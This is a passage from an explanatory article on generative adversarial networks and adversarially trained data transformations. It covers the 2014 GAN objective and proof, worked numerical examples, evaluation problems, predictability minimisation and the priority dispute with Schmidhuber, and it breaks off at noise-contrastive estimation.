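# Generative adversarial networks and the adversarial training of learned data transformations

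## What does it mean to train a data transformation against an adversary?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces artificial data, such as pictures of faces, and the other guesses whether a given picture is artificial or real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the first network to counterfeiters and the second to the police. By 2015 researchers were also using this arrangement to train networks that alter data so that an opponent cannot recover certain information from it. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) used it to remove surnames from photographs of faces, and to recode personal records so that an opposing network could no longer determine a person's sex. In both uses, one network transforms data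 and is judged by how well the result defeats a second network, the adversary.

### Networks, losses and distributions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is somewhat like a sound engineer's mixing desk, where microphone signals go in, one mix comes out, and the positions of the sliders determine the mix. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand.

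Setting the parameters requires a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. For a bus timetable, the loss might be the average gap, in minutes, between the printed and actual arrival times. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a computer works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves that parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

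A probability distribution describes how often each possible value occurs. For example, a commuter's journey might usually take half an hour, sometimes forty minutes, and occasionally more than an hour. These times have a distribution, and a single morning's journey time is a sample from it. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or medical records, and a data set is only a collection of samples. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) builds the standard learning problem from a distribution over pairs of inputs and right answers, a loss, and a class of functions to choose from.

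### Transformations, and what leaks through them

A learned transformation is a function, learned by a neural network, that turns an input such as random noise, an image or a record into an output meant for further use. When the output is a list of numbers, the network is called an encoder and the list is called a representation. For example, an encoder might turn a hospital record with two hundred fields into a list of thirty numbers. The hospital then gives these lists to outside researchers, who use them to build predictors.

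Suppose the hospital does not want that list to disclose the patient's sex. Sex is then the sensitive attribute, the variable to hide. Deleting the "sex" column is not enough because, as Edwards and Storkey point out, any other variable that depends on the deleted one still carries information about it. Height, prescriptions and past diagnoses would together reveal the sex of most patients, and nobody can list every such combination in advance.

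The adversary replaces that list. It is a network trained alongside the encoder to recover the sensitive attribute from the representation, and its success gives a running estimate of how much of the attribute remains. Edwards and Storkey call this "an adaptive measure of dependence". It is adaptive because, when the encoder removes one way of recovering the attribute, the adversary may find another with further training.

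### Scoring the adversary

The adversary outputs a probability, for instance 0.9 that this patient is female. The usual score is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer. If the patient is female, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. If the patient is male, the probability assigned to the true answer was only 0.1, and the loss is about 2.303. The loss grows without limit as a wrong guess approaches certainty.

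What does a guess cost when the representation tells the adversary nothing? Take a data set with as many women as men, and let the adversary give every patient the same probability q of being female. Its average cost is

−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = ½. There it equals −log ½, or log 2, about 0.693. That is the figure to look for when the hidden attribute is a balanced yes-or-no one: an adversary whose log loss stays at 0.693 is doing no better than a coin.

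The benchmark depends on how common each value of the attribute is. If 70 per cent of a hospital's patients are women, the best blind guess is a 0.7 probability that a patient is a woman, which gives a log loss of about 0.611. An adversary's log loss of 0.611 therefore means no leakage in that hospital, but some leakage in one with equal numbers of women and men. For an attribute with K equally common values, the best blind guess gives a log loss of log K.

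### The common template

Training pulls the two networks in opposite directions. It adjusts the transformation to keep the task loss low while keeping the adversary's success low as well, and it adjusts the adversary to make that success high. In one formula:

min over T, max over A, of [ task loss(T) + λ × success(T, A) ]

Here T stands for the parameters of the transformation, A for those of the adversary, and λ for a positive weight that the designer chooses. Success can be measured as minus the adversary's log loss, so it is 0 for a perfect adversary and −0.693 for one that gives equal probability to both values of a balanced attribute. The task loss does not depend on A, so the adversary raises the whole expression exactly when it raises its own success. An expression that one side is trained to minimize and the other to maximize is called a minimax objective.

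The task loss measures how useful the output still is. Edwards and Storkey combine two separately weighted terms: the log loss of a predictor network that guesses a useful label from the representation, and the squared error of a decoder network that tries to rebuild the original input from it. Both networks train with the encoder to reduce this loss. Either weight can be zero. Removing text from photographs, for example, involves no label, so the predictor is not needed.

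The template has changed little since. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025), which studies how to allocate flood aid in Bangladesh, uses an encoder, a predictor of damage and an adversary that guesses protected attributes. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predict age from gene-activity data in mice, using an adversarial objective to suppress information about attributes such as the tissue a sample came from. Some designs no longer fit the single formula. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) trains an encoder with two ordinary predictors and two adversarial ones, and the resulting game is no longer zero-sum.

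The formula needs a task term because without one, as Edwards and Storkey note, it has a trivial solution in which the encoder outputs the same list of numbers for every input. The adversary can learn nothing from this constant output, but the output is also useless.

The task term rules this out only if λ is small enough. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the label to predict and the attribute to hide are both balanced binary variables, log loss scores both predictions, and there are only three encoders to choose from. Training selects the encoder with the lowest total.

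| Encoder | Task loss | Adversary's log loss | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes nearly everything on | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.70 |
| Hides most of the attribute | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.30 | −6.15 |
| Constant output | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | −6.24 |

When hiding has no weight (λ = 0), the leaky encoder scores best. At λ = 1, the best encoder is the one that gives up a little accuracy for a lot of concealment. At λ = 10, the constant encoder is best again, as it is on these figures for any λ above about 8. Whoever trains the encoder has to choose how much usefulness to give up for concealment, because the mathematics doesn't determine λ.

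The formula also assumes the best possible adversary for each setting of the encoder ("max over A"), which training does not deliver. Edwards and Storkey call this unrealistic to expect and have the two sides take turns instead. The adversary takes a single gradient step on one small batch of records, then the encoder and its helpers take one on the next batch. Edwards and Storkey offer a record of good results but no proof that this converges. Beating the adversary it trained with therefore doesn't show that an encoder would beat every possible one, so careful studies also test it with an attacker, a classifier trained from scratch once the encoder is frozen.

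### Telling two sets apart is predicting an attribute

Comparing two sets is formally a special case of predicting an attribute, so the police in the counterfeiting story are doing the same kind of task as the adversary that guesses a patient's sex from a record. The police compare two piles of banknotes. If we combine the piles and label each note with a variable S, which is 1 if the note is genuine and 0 if it is forged, then telling the piles apart is the same as predicting S from the note.

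Goodfellow and colleagues make this observation about the discriminator, the GAN's adversary, which is in effect trained to estimate the probability that a sample came from the real data. Edwards and Storkey use it to describe several lines of work in the same way. In a GAN, S indicates whether a sample is real or generated. In domain adaptation, which adapts a model trained on data of one origin (the source) to data of another (the target), S indicates the origin. In fairness and privacy work, S indicates sex, race or the presence of a name. When S has only two values, predicting it also amounts to comparing two distributions, so an adversary that predicts sex is comparing the distribution of women's representations with that of men's. Prediction is the more general notion because it also covers attributes with many values.

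One difference remains, and it explains why the GAN has no separate task term. The generator, the network that makes the GAN's artificial samples, controls only one of the two sets. The real data stay fixed, so a generator that produced the same picture every time would be easy to detect. An encoder changes both sets, because source and target records, or men's and women's, all pass through it. Only a task that needs the records kept apart prevents the encoder from mapping them all to a single point.

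### Minimax and saddle points

Ordinary training minimizes a single loss. With an adversary, each side has its own loss, which depends on both sides' parameters, but each side can change only its own parameters. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, gives this as the reason for calling the arrangement a game. In his smallest example, one player controls a single number x and changes it to lower the value V = xy, while the other controls a single number y and changes it to raise V.

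The minimax solution is the x with the smallest worst case, where the worst case is the highest value the opponent can reach by choosing y. If x is positive, the opponent can make the value as high as it likes by choosing a large enough y. If x is negative, it can do the same with a large negative y. The solution is therefore x = 0, where the value stays at 0 whatever y the opponent chooses.

The point x = 0, y = 0 is also a saddle point, a pair of settings at which neither player can improve the shared value by changing its own setting alone. *R-GTD* (2026) gives the usual definition as a pair of inequalities. Written for x and y, with stars for the saddle point, they are

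V(x\*, y) ≤ V(x\*, y\*) ≤ V(x, y\*) for every x and y.

In the example, all three terms are 0, so the condition only just holds. Goodfellow calls the equilibrium "something of a pathological" one because when one player is at zero, the other's moves have no effect.

A min-max problem can have a minimax value without having a saddle point, though papers often treat the two ideas as one. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025), for example, introduces min-max problems as "a.k.a. saddle-point problems". Suppose one player chooses x and another chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The first player wants (x − y)² to be small, and the second wants it to be large. If the first player must choose first, the best choice is ½, the second player then picks 0 or 1, and the result is ¼, which is the minimax value. If the second player chooses first, the first player matches y and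 the result is 0. There is no saddle point because one player can always do better by changing their number. If x and y differ, the first player can match y, and if they are equal, the second player can move away from x.

According to *R-GTD*, the two notions are guaranteed to agree if the value is convex (bowl-shaped) in the minimiser's variable and concave (dome-shaped) in the maximiser's, along with some mild technical conditions. The function (x − y)² is convex in both variables, so it doesn't meet this requirement. Deep networks don't guarantee it either. Goodfellow warns that the reassuring theorems about GANs rely on convexity, which is lost when the players are networks and training adjusts their parameters. Gradient steps may therefore not find the saddle point that the theory describes.

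### The other "adversarial training"

The phrase "adversarial training" also names a different practice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, studied classifiers that give wrong answers when someone makes a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input. They trained the classifier on these altered inputs as well as on clean ones. On images of handwritten digits, this cut one kind of network's error rate on altered inputs from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise uses the phrase to mean adding such examples, with their correct labels, to the training data.

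The shared vocabulary has a basis. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, also write this practice as a minimax problem, in which the classifier minimises its loss under the worst permitted change to each input, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy note that it can be read as a game. But the opponent there is a small alteration computed afresh for each input, which need not be a network with its own parameters, and the aim is a classifier that keeps giving the right answer, not one that hides information. Burst (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, compares the two practices and concludes that they are independent and should not be confused. Below, "adversarial training" always means training a transformation against an adversary network.

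## What game did the 2014 GAN paper define, and what did it prove?

A generative model learns from a set of samples to produce new ones of the same kind. In 2014 the usual way to build one was to write down a formula that assigns a probability to every possible output, then adjust its parameters to make the training examples as probable as possible. A neural network can easily give every image a positive score, but probabilities must add up to 1, so turning the scores into probabilities means dividing each one by the sum of the scores of all possible images. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that sum has 2^784 terms, a number with 237 digits. The sum is called the partition function, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe it and its gradient as intractable for all but the most trivial models.

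Researchers estimated it with Markov chains instead. A Markov chain starts from some image and repeatedly makes small random changes to it. The changes follow a rule that eventually makes each image turn up about as often as the model's formula specifies. This can take a very long time, and Goodfellow says there is no clear way to test whether a chain has run long enough. Deep Boltzmann machines, among the most successful generative models of the time, needed such chains during training and again to draw each new sample. Generative stochastic networks had no such formula but still sampled by running a chain. Variational autoencoders, which two other groups had just introduced, needed no chain, but they maximise a lower bound on the probability of the data. If the bound is too loose, the model can learn the wrong distribution even from unlimited data.

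A GAN uses a network that produces samples in a single pass, and trains it by comparing those samples with real ones. This requires no formula for probabilities, no Markov chain and no variational bound.

### The value function

The generator G takes a list of random numbers z, drawn from a simple fixed distribution p_z, and turns it into a sample G(z). Together, p_z and G determine the distribution of these samples, p_g, which is never written down explicitly. For example, if z is a single random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and G outputs A when z is below 0.9 and B otherwise, then p_g gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1.

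The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs D(x), its probability that x came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues define the game by one quantity, which the discriminator's training makes large and the generator's training makes small:

min over G, max over D, of V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E_x is the average over real samples, and E_z is the average over the generator's noise. The first term rewards the discriminator for giving real samples a high probability of being real, and the second rewards it for giving generated samples a low one. Neither term can exceed 0, so V is at most 0, and it approaches 0 only when the discriminator is nearly certain and nearly always right. A discriminator that outputs ½ for everything gets V = log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.386.

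If half the samples are real and half are generated, the discriminator's average log loss, described in the previous section, is −V/2. Only the second term of V depends on G.

### The training algorithm

The networks take turns. One round of the paper's Algorithm 1 runs as follows:

1. Draw m noise samples and m real examples.
2. Average log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))) over these two small batches, and move the discriminator's parameters one step in the direction that raises the average.
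3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the discriminator has taken k steps.
4. Draw m fresh noise samples, average log(1 − D(G(z))) over them, and move the generator's parameters one step in the direction that lowers the average.

Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, meaning one discriminator step and one generator step per round, because it required the least computation. They wrote that training the discriminator to completion before every generator step would take far too much computation, and that with a finite data set the discriminator would overfit by memorizing the training examples. They hoped the discriminator would stay close to its best setting as long as the generator changed slowly. A larger k should keep it closer, but by 2016 Goodfellow had found that extra discriminator steps did not usually bring a clear improvement, and he recommended one step for each network.

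Step 4 uses no real data, so the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator. For each generated image, the computer works out how D's output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and from this how to adjust each of the generator's parameters. "Generative Adversarial Nets" lists this indirect learning as a possible advantage, since training never copies parts of the real examples directly into the generator's parameters. The method also requires an output that can change by small amounts, so in its original form it could not model discrete data. The generator that outputs only A or B therefore illustrates the mathematics but could not be trained this way.

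Early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects almost every generated sample, the average in step 4 hardly responds to changes in G, so the paper suggests training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The theory below concerns the original version.

### The best discriminator

Suppose the generator is fixed and D may be any function at all, not just one that a particular network can compute. Writing both averages as sums over the possible samples gives

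V = Σ_x [ p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) ],

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. D is free to take a different value at every x, so each term can be maximised by itself. Call the two probabilities a and b, and call the discriminator's output y. The term is then a log y + b log(1 − y). Its slope, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero at y = a/(a + b), and since the curve is dome-shaped this is its highest point. The best discriminator is therefore

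D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If we mix equal numbers of real and generated samples, D\*(x) is the fraction of the copies of x that are real.

Putting D\* back into V leaves a quantity that depends on the generator alone, which the paper calls C(G):

C(G) = Σ_x p_data(x) log [ p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)) ] + Σ_x p_g(x) log [ p_g(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)) ].

To see what this measures, we need the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), the average of the log ratio of two distributions when the samples come from the first. Let m be the half-and-half mixture, (p_data + p_g)/2. The denominators in C(G) are equal to 2m, so each logarithm splits into log(p/m) − log 2, with p standing for p_data or p_g. The two −log 2 terms add up to −log 4, which leaves

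C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is half the sum of those two KL terms. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, fills in a step that the original paper assumes: a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions agree (except possibly on a set of outcomes with total probability zero). The same holds for the JSD. So the lowest possible value of C(G) is −log 4, and the generator reaches it only when p_g = p_data. This is Theorem 1 of the 2014 paper.

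### A worked example

Let the real data consist of A and B in equal proportions, and let the generator produce A nine times out of ten. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 for A and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833 for B. It leans towards "generated" on seeing A, which the generator makes too often, and towards "real" on seeing B. The value of the game is

0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 = −1.183,

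which is 0.203 above the minimum of −1.386. Half of that, 0.102, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The table gives the same figures for other generators.

| Generator's probabilities of A and B | D\*(A) | D\*(B) | C(G) | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.357 | 0.833 | −1.183 | 0.102 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.714 | −1.285 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.333 | −0.955 | 0.216 |

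If the generator produced only a third kind of output, one that never appears in the data, the discriminator could tell real samples from generated ones perfectly. C(G) would then be 0, and the JSD would be log 2, its maximum.

Goodfellow and colleagues state that the game ends at a saddle point, and the third row of the table is one. When the generator matches the data, no discriminator does better than the one that outputs ½ everywhere. With that discriminator, V is −log 4 whatever the generator produces, so changing the generator can neither lower V nor raise it. The saddle-point condition therefore holds only with equality on the generator's side, as in the game V = xy.

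### The hidden attribute behind the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The derivation so far looks specific to generators, but it is one case of a result about any adversary that log loss scores. Let S be the attribute to hide and R the representation. For a given r, let p(s|r) be the true probability of each value of the attribute, and let q(s|r) be the adversary's guess. The adversary's expected log loss then splits into two parts:

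expected log loss = H(S|R) + average over r of KL( p(·|r) ‖ q(·|r) ).

H(S|R) is the conditional entropy, the average of −log p(s|r). It measures the uncertainty about S that remains once R is known, which no adversary can reduce. The second part is the extra loss from guessing the wrong probabilities. It is zero when the adversary outputs the true probabilities, so the best possible adversary has a log loss of H(S|R).

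The mutual information between R and S is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about S: I(R; S) = H(S) − H(S|R). H(S) is the log loss of the best guess made without seeing R, which was 0.693 and 0.611 for the two hospitals in the previous section. The encoder can't change how common each value of the attribute is, so H(S) is fixed, and raising the best adversary's log loss, H(S|R), lowers the mutual information by the same amount. The mutual information is zero only when R and S are statistically independent.

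Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy*, derive this for a network that alters records before their release, subject to a limit on how much it may distort them. For an encoder trained together with a predictor of a useful label Y, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, follow the same steps as the GAN proof. They first find the best adversary and the best predictor for a fixed encoder, then substitute both into the objective. What is left for the encoder to minimise is

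H(Y|R) − γ H(S|R),

where γ is the weight on hiding, the λ of the common template. Xie and colleagues distinguish two situations. When the attribute has nothing to do with the label, as with the lighting in a photograph and the identity of the person in it, both terms can reach their best values together, and with enough capacity the choice of γ makes no difference to the solution. When the two are related, as age and savings are, hiding the attribute costs accuracy and γ fixes the compromise.

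For a GAN, the sample X takes the place of R, and S is whether X is real or generated. The training procedure shows the discriminator equal numbers of each, so H(S) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. The best discriminator's log loss in the worked example is 1.183/2 = 0.591, and 0.693 − 0.591 = 0.102, which is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In general, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions equals the mutual information between a sample from their half-and-half mixture and the label that identifies its source. *The Representation Jensen-Rényi Divergence* (2021) cites this as a well-known result in information theory. If the generator drives the divergence to zero, a sample therefore carries no information about whether it is real or generated.

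Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, use the split of the log loss to work out how an imperfect discriminator affects the measured divergence. Log 2 minus the discriminator's log loss falls short of the true divergence by exactly the KL part. Suppose the discriminator in the example has not finished training and outputs 0.45 for A and 0.7 for B, where the best outputs are 0.357 and 0.833. Its log loss is 0.618, which gives an estimated divergence of 0.075, while the true value is 0.102. An imperfect discriminator always gives an estimate that is too low. In the same way, a weak adversary that predicts sex or identity makes the leakage look smaller than it is.

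The result also depends on the log loss. Huang and colleagues show that if the adversary must guess a single value and is scored only on whether it is right, the same game limits how often it can guess correctly, which is weaker protection. In the hospital where 70 per cent of patients are women, a representation might sort the patients into two equally large groups, one 60 per cent women and the other 80 per cent. The best guess is "woman" in both groups, so it is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as without the representation. But the best log loss drops from 0.611 to 0.587, because the representation carries some information about sex.

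### The convergence proof and its assumptions

Theorem 1 identifies the goal but does not show that training reaches it. Proposition 2 of the 2014 paper gives conditions under which it does. The generator and discriminator must have enough capacity to represent the functions used in the proof. The discriminator must reach its optimum before every generator update. Each update must be a small step that lowers the value by changing the distribution p_g itself, as though the probability of each possible image could be adjusted directly.

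The example shows how the proof works. A single number g, the probability of producing A, describes the generator. For a fixed discriminator, V is a straight line in g, since g only determines how often each of two fixed penalties applies. Each discriminator gives its own line, and C is the height of the highest line at each g. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always bowl-shaped, and Theorem 1 shows that this bowl's only lowest point is at g = 0.5. The best discriminator's line touches the bowl at the current g, so the two have the same slope there. At g = 0.9 that slope is 1.35, so reducing g reduces the value. Small steps downhill, with a new best discriminator after each one, lead to the bottom. The general proof replaces g with the whole distribution p_g and is otherwise the same.

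The steps have to be small because the line is accurate only near the point where it touches the curve. If the discriminator stayed fixed at 0.357 and 0.833, the generator could follow the line to g = 0, producing only B, and V would fall to −2.398, below the supposed minimum. Once the discriminator has adjusted to the new generator, however, the true value is −0.955, as in the last row of the table, and the generator is further from the data than when it started. Training the generator too far against a fixed discriminator is one way to cause mode collapse.

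Real networks do not fully meet any of the conditions. With k = 1, the discriminator takes a single step and does not reach its optimum. A network of fixed size can represent only some distributions, and the right one may not be among them. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows what can happen in that case by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data that formed several clusters. Minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence directly produced a good fit to one cluster and ignored other parts of the data, whereas maximum likelihood covered all the data but also put a lot of probability where there was no data. The theorem's guarantee that the best generator matches the data does not help predict which mismatch to expect when a match is impossible.

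The most serious departure is that training adjusts the generator's parameters rather than p_g, so the value is no longer bowl-shaped. Suppose the generator has one parameter w, between −1 and 1, and produces A with probability w². The value now has two lowest points, at w = −0.71 and w = 0.71, with a ridge between them at w = 0. The slope at the top of the ridge is zero, so gradient descent starting there would never move, and the generator would produce only B. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged in their June 2014 preprint that a neural generator introduces "multiple critical points in parameter space". In the published version they wrote more bluntly that "the proofs do not apply", and appealed to the good performance of such networks in practice. Barnett therefore defines the idealised game and the game between neural networks separately, and notes that neither result has a counterpart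 for the second game.

Later theory has filled some of the gap. *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022) stays in the setting of Proposition 2, minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence over probability distributions themselves. A theorem in *Learning Brenier Potentials with Convex Generative Adversarial Neural Networks* (2025) allows for restricted classes of generators and discriminators and for finite data. If the classes are well chosen, the divergence between generator and data falls, as the number of training samples grows, to at most the training error plus a constant that the choice of classes can make as small as desired. The training error is how much worse the trained generator does than the best generator in its class, when each faces the strongest discriminator in the discriminator class. More data and better-chosen networks can therefore reduce the other sources of error,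 but the theorem does not bound the error left by the optimisation.

### The experiments

The method had no guarantee of working with real networks, so the case for it in 2014 rested on experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues trained GANs on three collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), the Toronto Face Database, and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They fed noise only into the generator's first layer. They trained the discriminator with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step to reduce overfitting.

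The standard score for a generative model is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to real images it has not seen. A GAN has no formula for this density, so the paper estimated it with a Parzen window. This method places a small bell-shaped bump of probability around each image in a generated set and treats the average of the bumps as the model's distribution. Real test images score well if they lie close to generated ones. The researchers chose the width of the bumps using separate validation images. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

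| Model | MNIST | Toronto Face Database |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

On digits, the GAN scored 11 higher than the best rival, a gap nearly five times the standard error of the difference. On faces, it came second, 53 below the stacked autoencoder, but that gap is less than one standard error, so it doesn't show which model is better. For CIFAR-10, the paper shows pictures but gives no score.

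Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the measure has "somewhat high variance" and performs poorly in high-dimensional spaces, but they used it because they had nothing better. A year later, Theis and colleagues scored real MNIST training images in the same way and got 243, so a perfect generator would have had little room to improve on the GAN's 225. They also tested a simple model that used k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, to reduce the training images to 10,000 averages, and "generated" images by picking one of these averages at random. This model scored 313, well above the real data, although its true log-likelihood is minus infinity because it gives no probability to any image outside its list. The measure therefore can't establish that the GAN was better than its rivals at modelling digits, whatever the standard errors. Theis and colleagues advise against using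 it unless an application specifically calls for it. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that another technique, annealed importance sampling, estimates the likelihood about a hundred times more accurately.

The 2014 paper shows images drawn at random from the generator, not a selection of the best, and claims only that they are at least competitive with those of the better models in the literature. To show that the generator had not simply memorised its training set, the paper prints the nearest training image beside some of the samples. This check is limited because it measures nearness by comparing corresponding pixels. In examples from Theis and colleagues, shifting a CIFAR-10 photograph by two pixels was enough to make a different photograph the nearest match, so a generator that reproduced its training images with such a shift could pass the check.

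## Were GANs the first use of the idea?

The idea of training one neural network against another is older than GANs. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a method of this kind in 1991, and Analytics India Magazine reports that at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016 he declared this earlier work very similar to GANs. GANs themselves may have begun with one person in a single night, as the popular account says. According to MIT Technology Review, Ian Goodfellow was having a beer when he thought of pitting two neural networks against each other. He went home, coded into the early hours, and found that the program worked the first time.

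### Predictability minimisation

*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) condenses a technical report that Schmidhuber issued in December 1991. In it, a network turns each input into a code, a short list of numbers between 0 and 1, each produced by one output unit. The goal is a factorial code, in which every unit is statistically independent of the others. For playing cards, "red" and "picture card" could be two such units, because knowing a card's colour does not help in guessing whether it is a picture card. "Red" and "heart" could not, because every heart is red.

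Each unit has its own predictor, a separate network that receives the outputs of all the other units and guesses the output of this one. Training adjusts the predictors to make their squared errors small and the units to make the same errors large:

max over units, min over predictors, of V_C = ½ Σ (P_i − y_i)²

Here y_i is the output of unit i, P_i is its predictor's guess, and the sum runs over all units and all training inputs.

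With two units and four equally common inputs, the prediction error is 0 if the second unit always copies the first. If the four codes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, each unit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other's value. The best guess is then 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25, the largest error a unit can cause for a good predictor.

A unit that never changes also gives an error of 0, so the constant output that defeats the adversary in the common template is one of the worst outcomes here. The best predictor's average squared error equals the part of the unit's variance that cannot be predicted from the other units. Raising this error therefore pushes each unit to vary with the input and independently of the other units, so the method can work without a separate task loss.

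Schmidhuber conjectured that a binary factorial code maximises V_C whenever one exists, but he could justify this only in special cases. The maximum can also be hard to find. In one of his examples, with four inputs of unequal frequency, V_C is 2 for a factorial code and 1.9 for a code with dependent units. Seven of ten training runs found a factorial code, and the other three ended with codes from which the input could not be recovered.

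Training alternated between the predictors, which trained for five sweeps through the data, and the units, which changed while the predictors stayed fixed. Another version updated both at once after every input. It needed only one gradient calculation, because the units and the predictors use the same gradient with opposite signs. Schmidhuber warned that simultaneous updates could cause instability, and in that version he gave the predictors a learning rate ten times that of the units.

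The experiments were very small. In one, sixteen inputs each switched on a different one of sixteen input lines, and the network had to recode them with four units. It succeeded in one run in ten. In another, it succeeded in nine runs in ten, but the input already consisted of four independent bits, so copying it would have been a solution. According to Edwards and Storkey, papers in 1996 and 1999 applied the method to patches of natural images.

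### The two games side by side

| | Predictability minimisation | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| The transformation receives | Data | Random noise |
| It produces | A code | Artificial data |
| The adversary sees | Every unit of the code but one | One sample, real or generated |
| The adversary predicts | The remaining unit | Whether the sample is real |
| Score | Squared error | Log loss |
| Intended end point | Each unit is independent of the others | Generated data have the same distribution as real data |
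| Adversary's output there | The unit's average value | ½ |

In both games, the adversary ends up making the best guess it could make without seeing its input. A GAN's discriminator outputs 1/2. Each of Schmidhuber's predictors outputs the fraction of the time that its unit is 1, which could be 1/2 but could also be another value, such as 1/3.

An anonymous reviewer of the GAN paper described GANs as an inversion of predictability minimisation (PM). A GAN turns independent random numbers into a complicated distribution, and PM does the reverse. The reviewer asked whether the new method should be called "inverse PM". Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in their rebuttal that they had chosen independent noise for the experiments and that it was not an essential part of a GAN.

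The inversion also leaves out the step of generating new data. Someone with a factorial code and a decoder could do this by drawing each unit's value at random and decoding the result, but the 1992 article never proposes doing so. It describes an optional decoder, which its experiments leave out.

### The priority dispute

The GAN preprint of June 2014 does not mention predictability minimisation. When a reviewer asked for a comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues replied that the final version would probably include the requested citations. They also played down the resemblance, arguing that nearly all engineering involves competition between forces of some kind. In the published paper, however, they call predictability minimisation the "most relevant work" among earlier uses of competing networks and list three differences between it and GANs.

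Goodfellow and his colleagues write that competition is the sole training criterion of a GAN, whereas in predictability minimisation it is only a regulariser, an extra term that shapes a network while it learns some other task. Schmidhuber's 1992 article describes versions with additional terms, one for reconstructing the input and one for pushing units towards 0 or 1. But he says he prefers the version that replaces those terms with the contest over prediction errors, and all the illustrative experiments he reports use that contest alone.

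"Generative Adversarial Nets" also states that predictability minimisation has an objective function to minimise, while a GAN is a minimax game. This is wrong, because in the 1992 article the units maximise the function that the predictors minimise. The article describes this as "a symmetry between two forces that fight each other". Schmidhuber published a correction in 2019.

The remaining claimed difference is in what the networks compete over. Predictability minimisation compares two single numbers, a unit's output and a prediction of it, while a GAN's generator produces a whole image that the discriminator takes as input. This is largely right, but it understates one similarity. Schmidhuber's predictors also take the other network's output as input, and the units learn partly from gradients that pass back through the predictors, much as a generator learns through its discriminator.

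In 2019 Schmidhuber also made the broader claim that GANs are an application of a scheme he had introduced in 1990 under the name artificial curiosity. In that scheme, one network produces outputs and a second learns to predict their effects, and one network minimises the quantity that the other maximises. The scheme becomes a GAN when the effect is defined as 1 if the output belongs to a given set, such as a collection of photographs, and 0 otherwise.

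The 1990 scheme fits the generator well, since training the generator raises the discriminator's loss on generated pictures, which are labeled 0. But if the discriminator saw only those pictures, the right answer would almost always be 0, and it would learn to output 0 every time. A GAN therefore also shows it real samples, so the game compares the generator's distribution with that of the data. The contest can reasonably be described as a case of the 1990 scheme, but the theorem that the best generator reproduces the data does not follow from the scheme alone.

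The dispute continues. In the 2026 commentary *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier describes Schmidhuber as still tracing GANs to his 1991 work.

### Classifiers that measured differences before 2014

Noise-contrastive estimation, a few years older than GANs, also learns about data by separating real samples from artificial ones. The artificial samples come from a fixed noise distribution q, typically a bell-shaped one with the same mean and covariance as the data. The method starts from a model p with adjustable parameters and uses

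D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

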